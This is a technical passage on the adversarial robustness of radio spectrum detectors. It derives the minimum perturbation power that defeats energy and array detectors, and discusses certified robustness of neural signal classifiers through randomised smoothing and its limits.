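For an unknown, noise-like signal in noise of known power, the likelihood-ratio test is the energy detector. Suppose a recording has average power M and the threshold is λ. To bring the power below the threshold, even an attacker who knows every sample needs a perturbation with an average power of at least

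P_min = (√M − √λ)²

The most efficient perturbation is a scaled copy of the received samples with the opposite sign. For the earlier detector, with 1,000 samples and a threshold of 1.074, a signal 10 dB above the noise gives an M of 11. The attacker then needs a power of 5.2, only about 3 dB less than the signal's. By contrast, perturbations 30 dB weaker than the signal were enough to fool the LoRa fingerprinting network. Coordinating many tiny changes gives no such advantage against the energy detector because it responds only to the total power.

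The same reasoning applies to array processing, which combines the signals from several antennas. The samples form a table Y with one row for each antenna. A standard likelihood-ratio test for a single signal from an unknown direction uses the largest singular value of Y, which measures the strongest pattern common to the antennas. A perturbation D can lower that value by at most the square root of D's total energy, and the attacker again cannot exceed this limit by spreading the energy over many small changes. The attacker also has to create the right perturbation at every antenna with one transmitter.

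The advantage disappears for weak signals. If the primary signal is 10 dB below the noise, M is 1.1, and the formula gives a perturbation 28 dB weaker than the signal. Few attackers could achieve this, because they would have to know the receiver's own noise, but the guarantee is no longer useful. Uncertainty about the noise power also raises the threshold, which reduces the margin.

The classical test cannot distinguish a radar from a phone, so an attacker could easily keep a radio off the channel if the radio always followed the test. Using the test only when the network classifies the channel as empty protects against a radar the network misses, but not against one it labels as a phone.

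### What a certificate covers

The formula for P_min is a simple certificate, a proof that no perturbation below a certain strength can change the decision on a given recording. Neural networks don't have such a simple formula, but randomised smoothing can provide one. The receiver makes many copies of the signal, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all, and reports the most common label. If noise with standard deviation σ in every real input number leaves that label in place with probability p, where p is more than a half, the label is safe from any perturbation whose total energy is below

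E_safe = (σ · z)²

where a bell-curve variable has probability p of lying less than z standard deviations above its mean. For p = 99%, z is 2.33. The receiver has to estimate p from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

Suppose a classifier gives the same label 99% of the time when noise 10 dB weaker than the signal is added to a block of 128 complex samples. Smoothing then certifies the label against perturbations at least 27 dB weaker than the signal. This would not cover many published attacks, which use perturbations between 10 and 20 dB weaker than the signal. Adding noise as strong as the signal would extend the certificate to perturbations at least 17 dB weaker, but only if the classifier still gave the same label 99% of the time. Smoothing also requires many classifications for each decision, and the added noise can reduce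 accuracy on signals that have not been attacked.

A more basic difficulty, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that designers cannot set a meaningful limit on a radio attacker's perturbation. A heavily altered image looks wrong to a person, but a receiver has no such check. An attacker can move closer or transmit at higher power, and a certificate for perturbations 27 dB weaker than the signal does not cover one only 10 dB weaker.

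A certificate also applies only to the numbers that enter the smoothed classifier. It does not cover an attack that disrupts the receiver's gain control or timing before that point, unless the proof includes those steps. It guarantees that the label stays the same, even if the classifier would have mislabeled the signal without an attack. It does not cover emulation either, because a classifier that labels a copied radar waveform "radar" has identified the waveform correctly.
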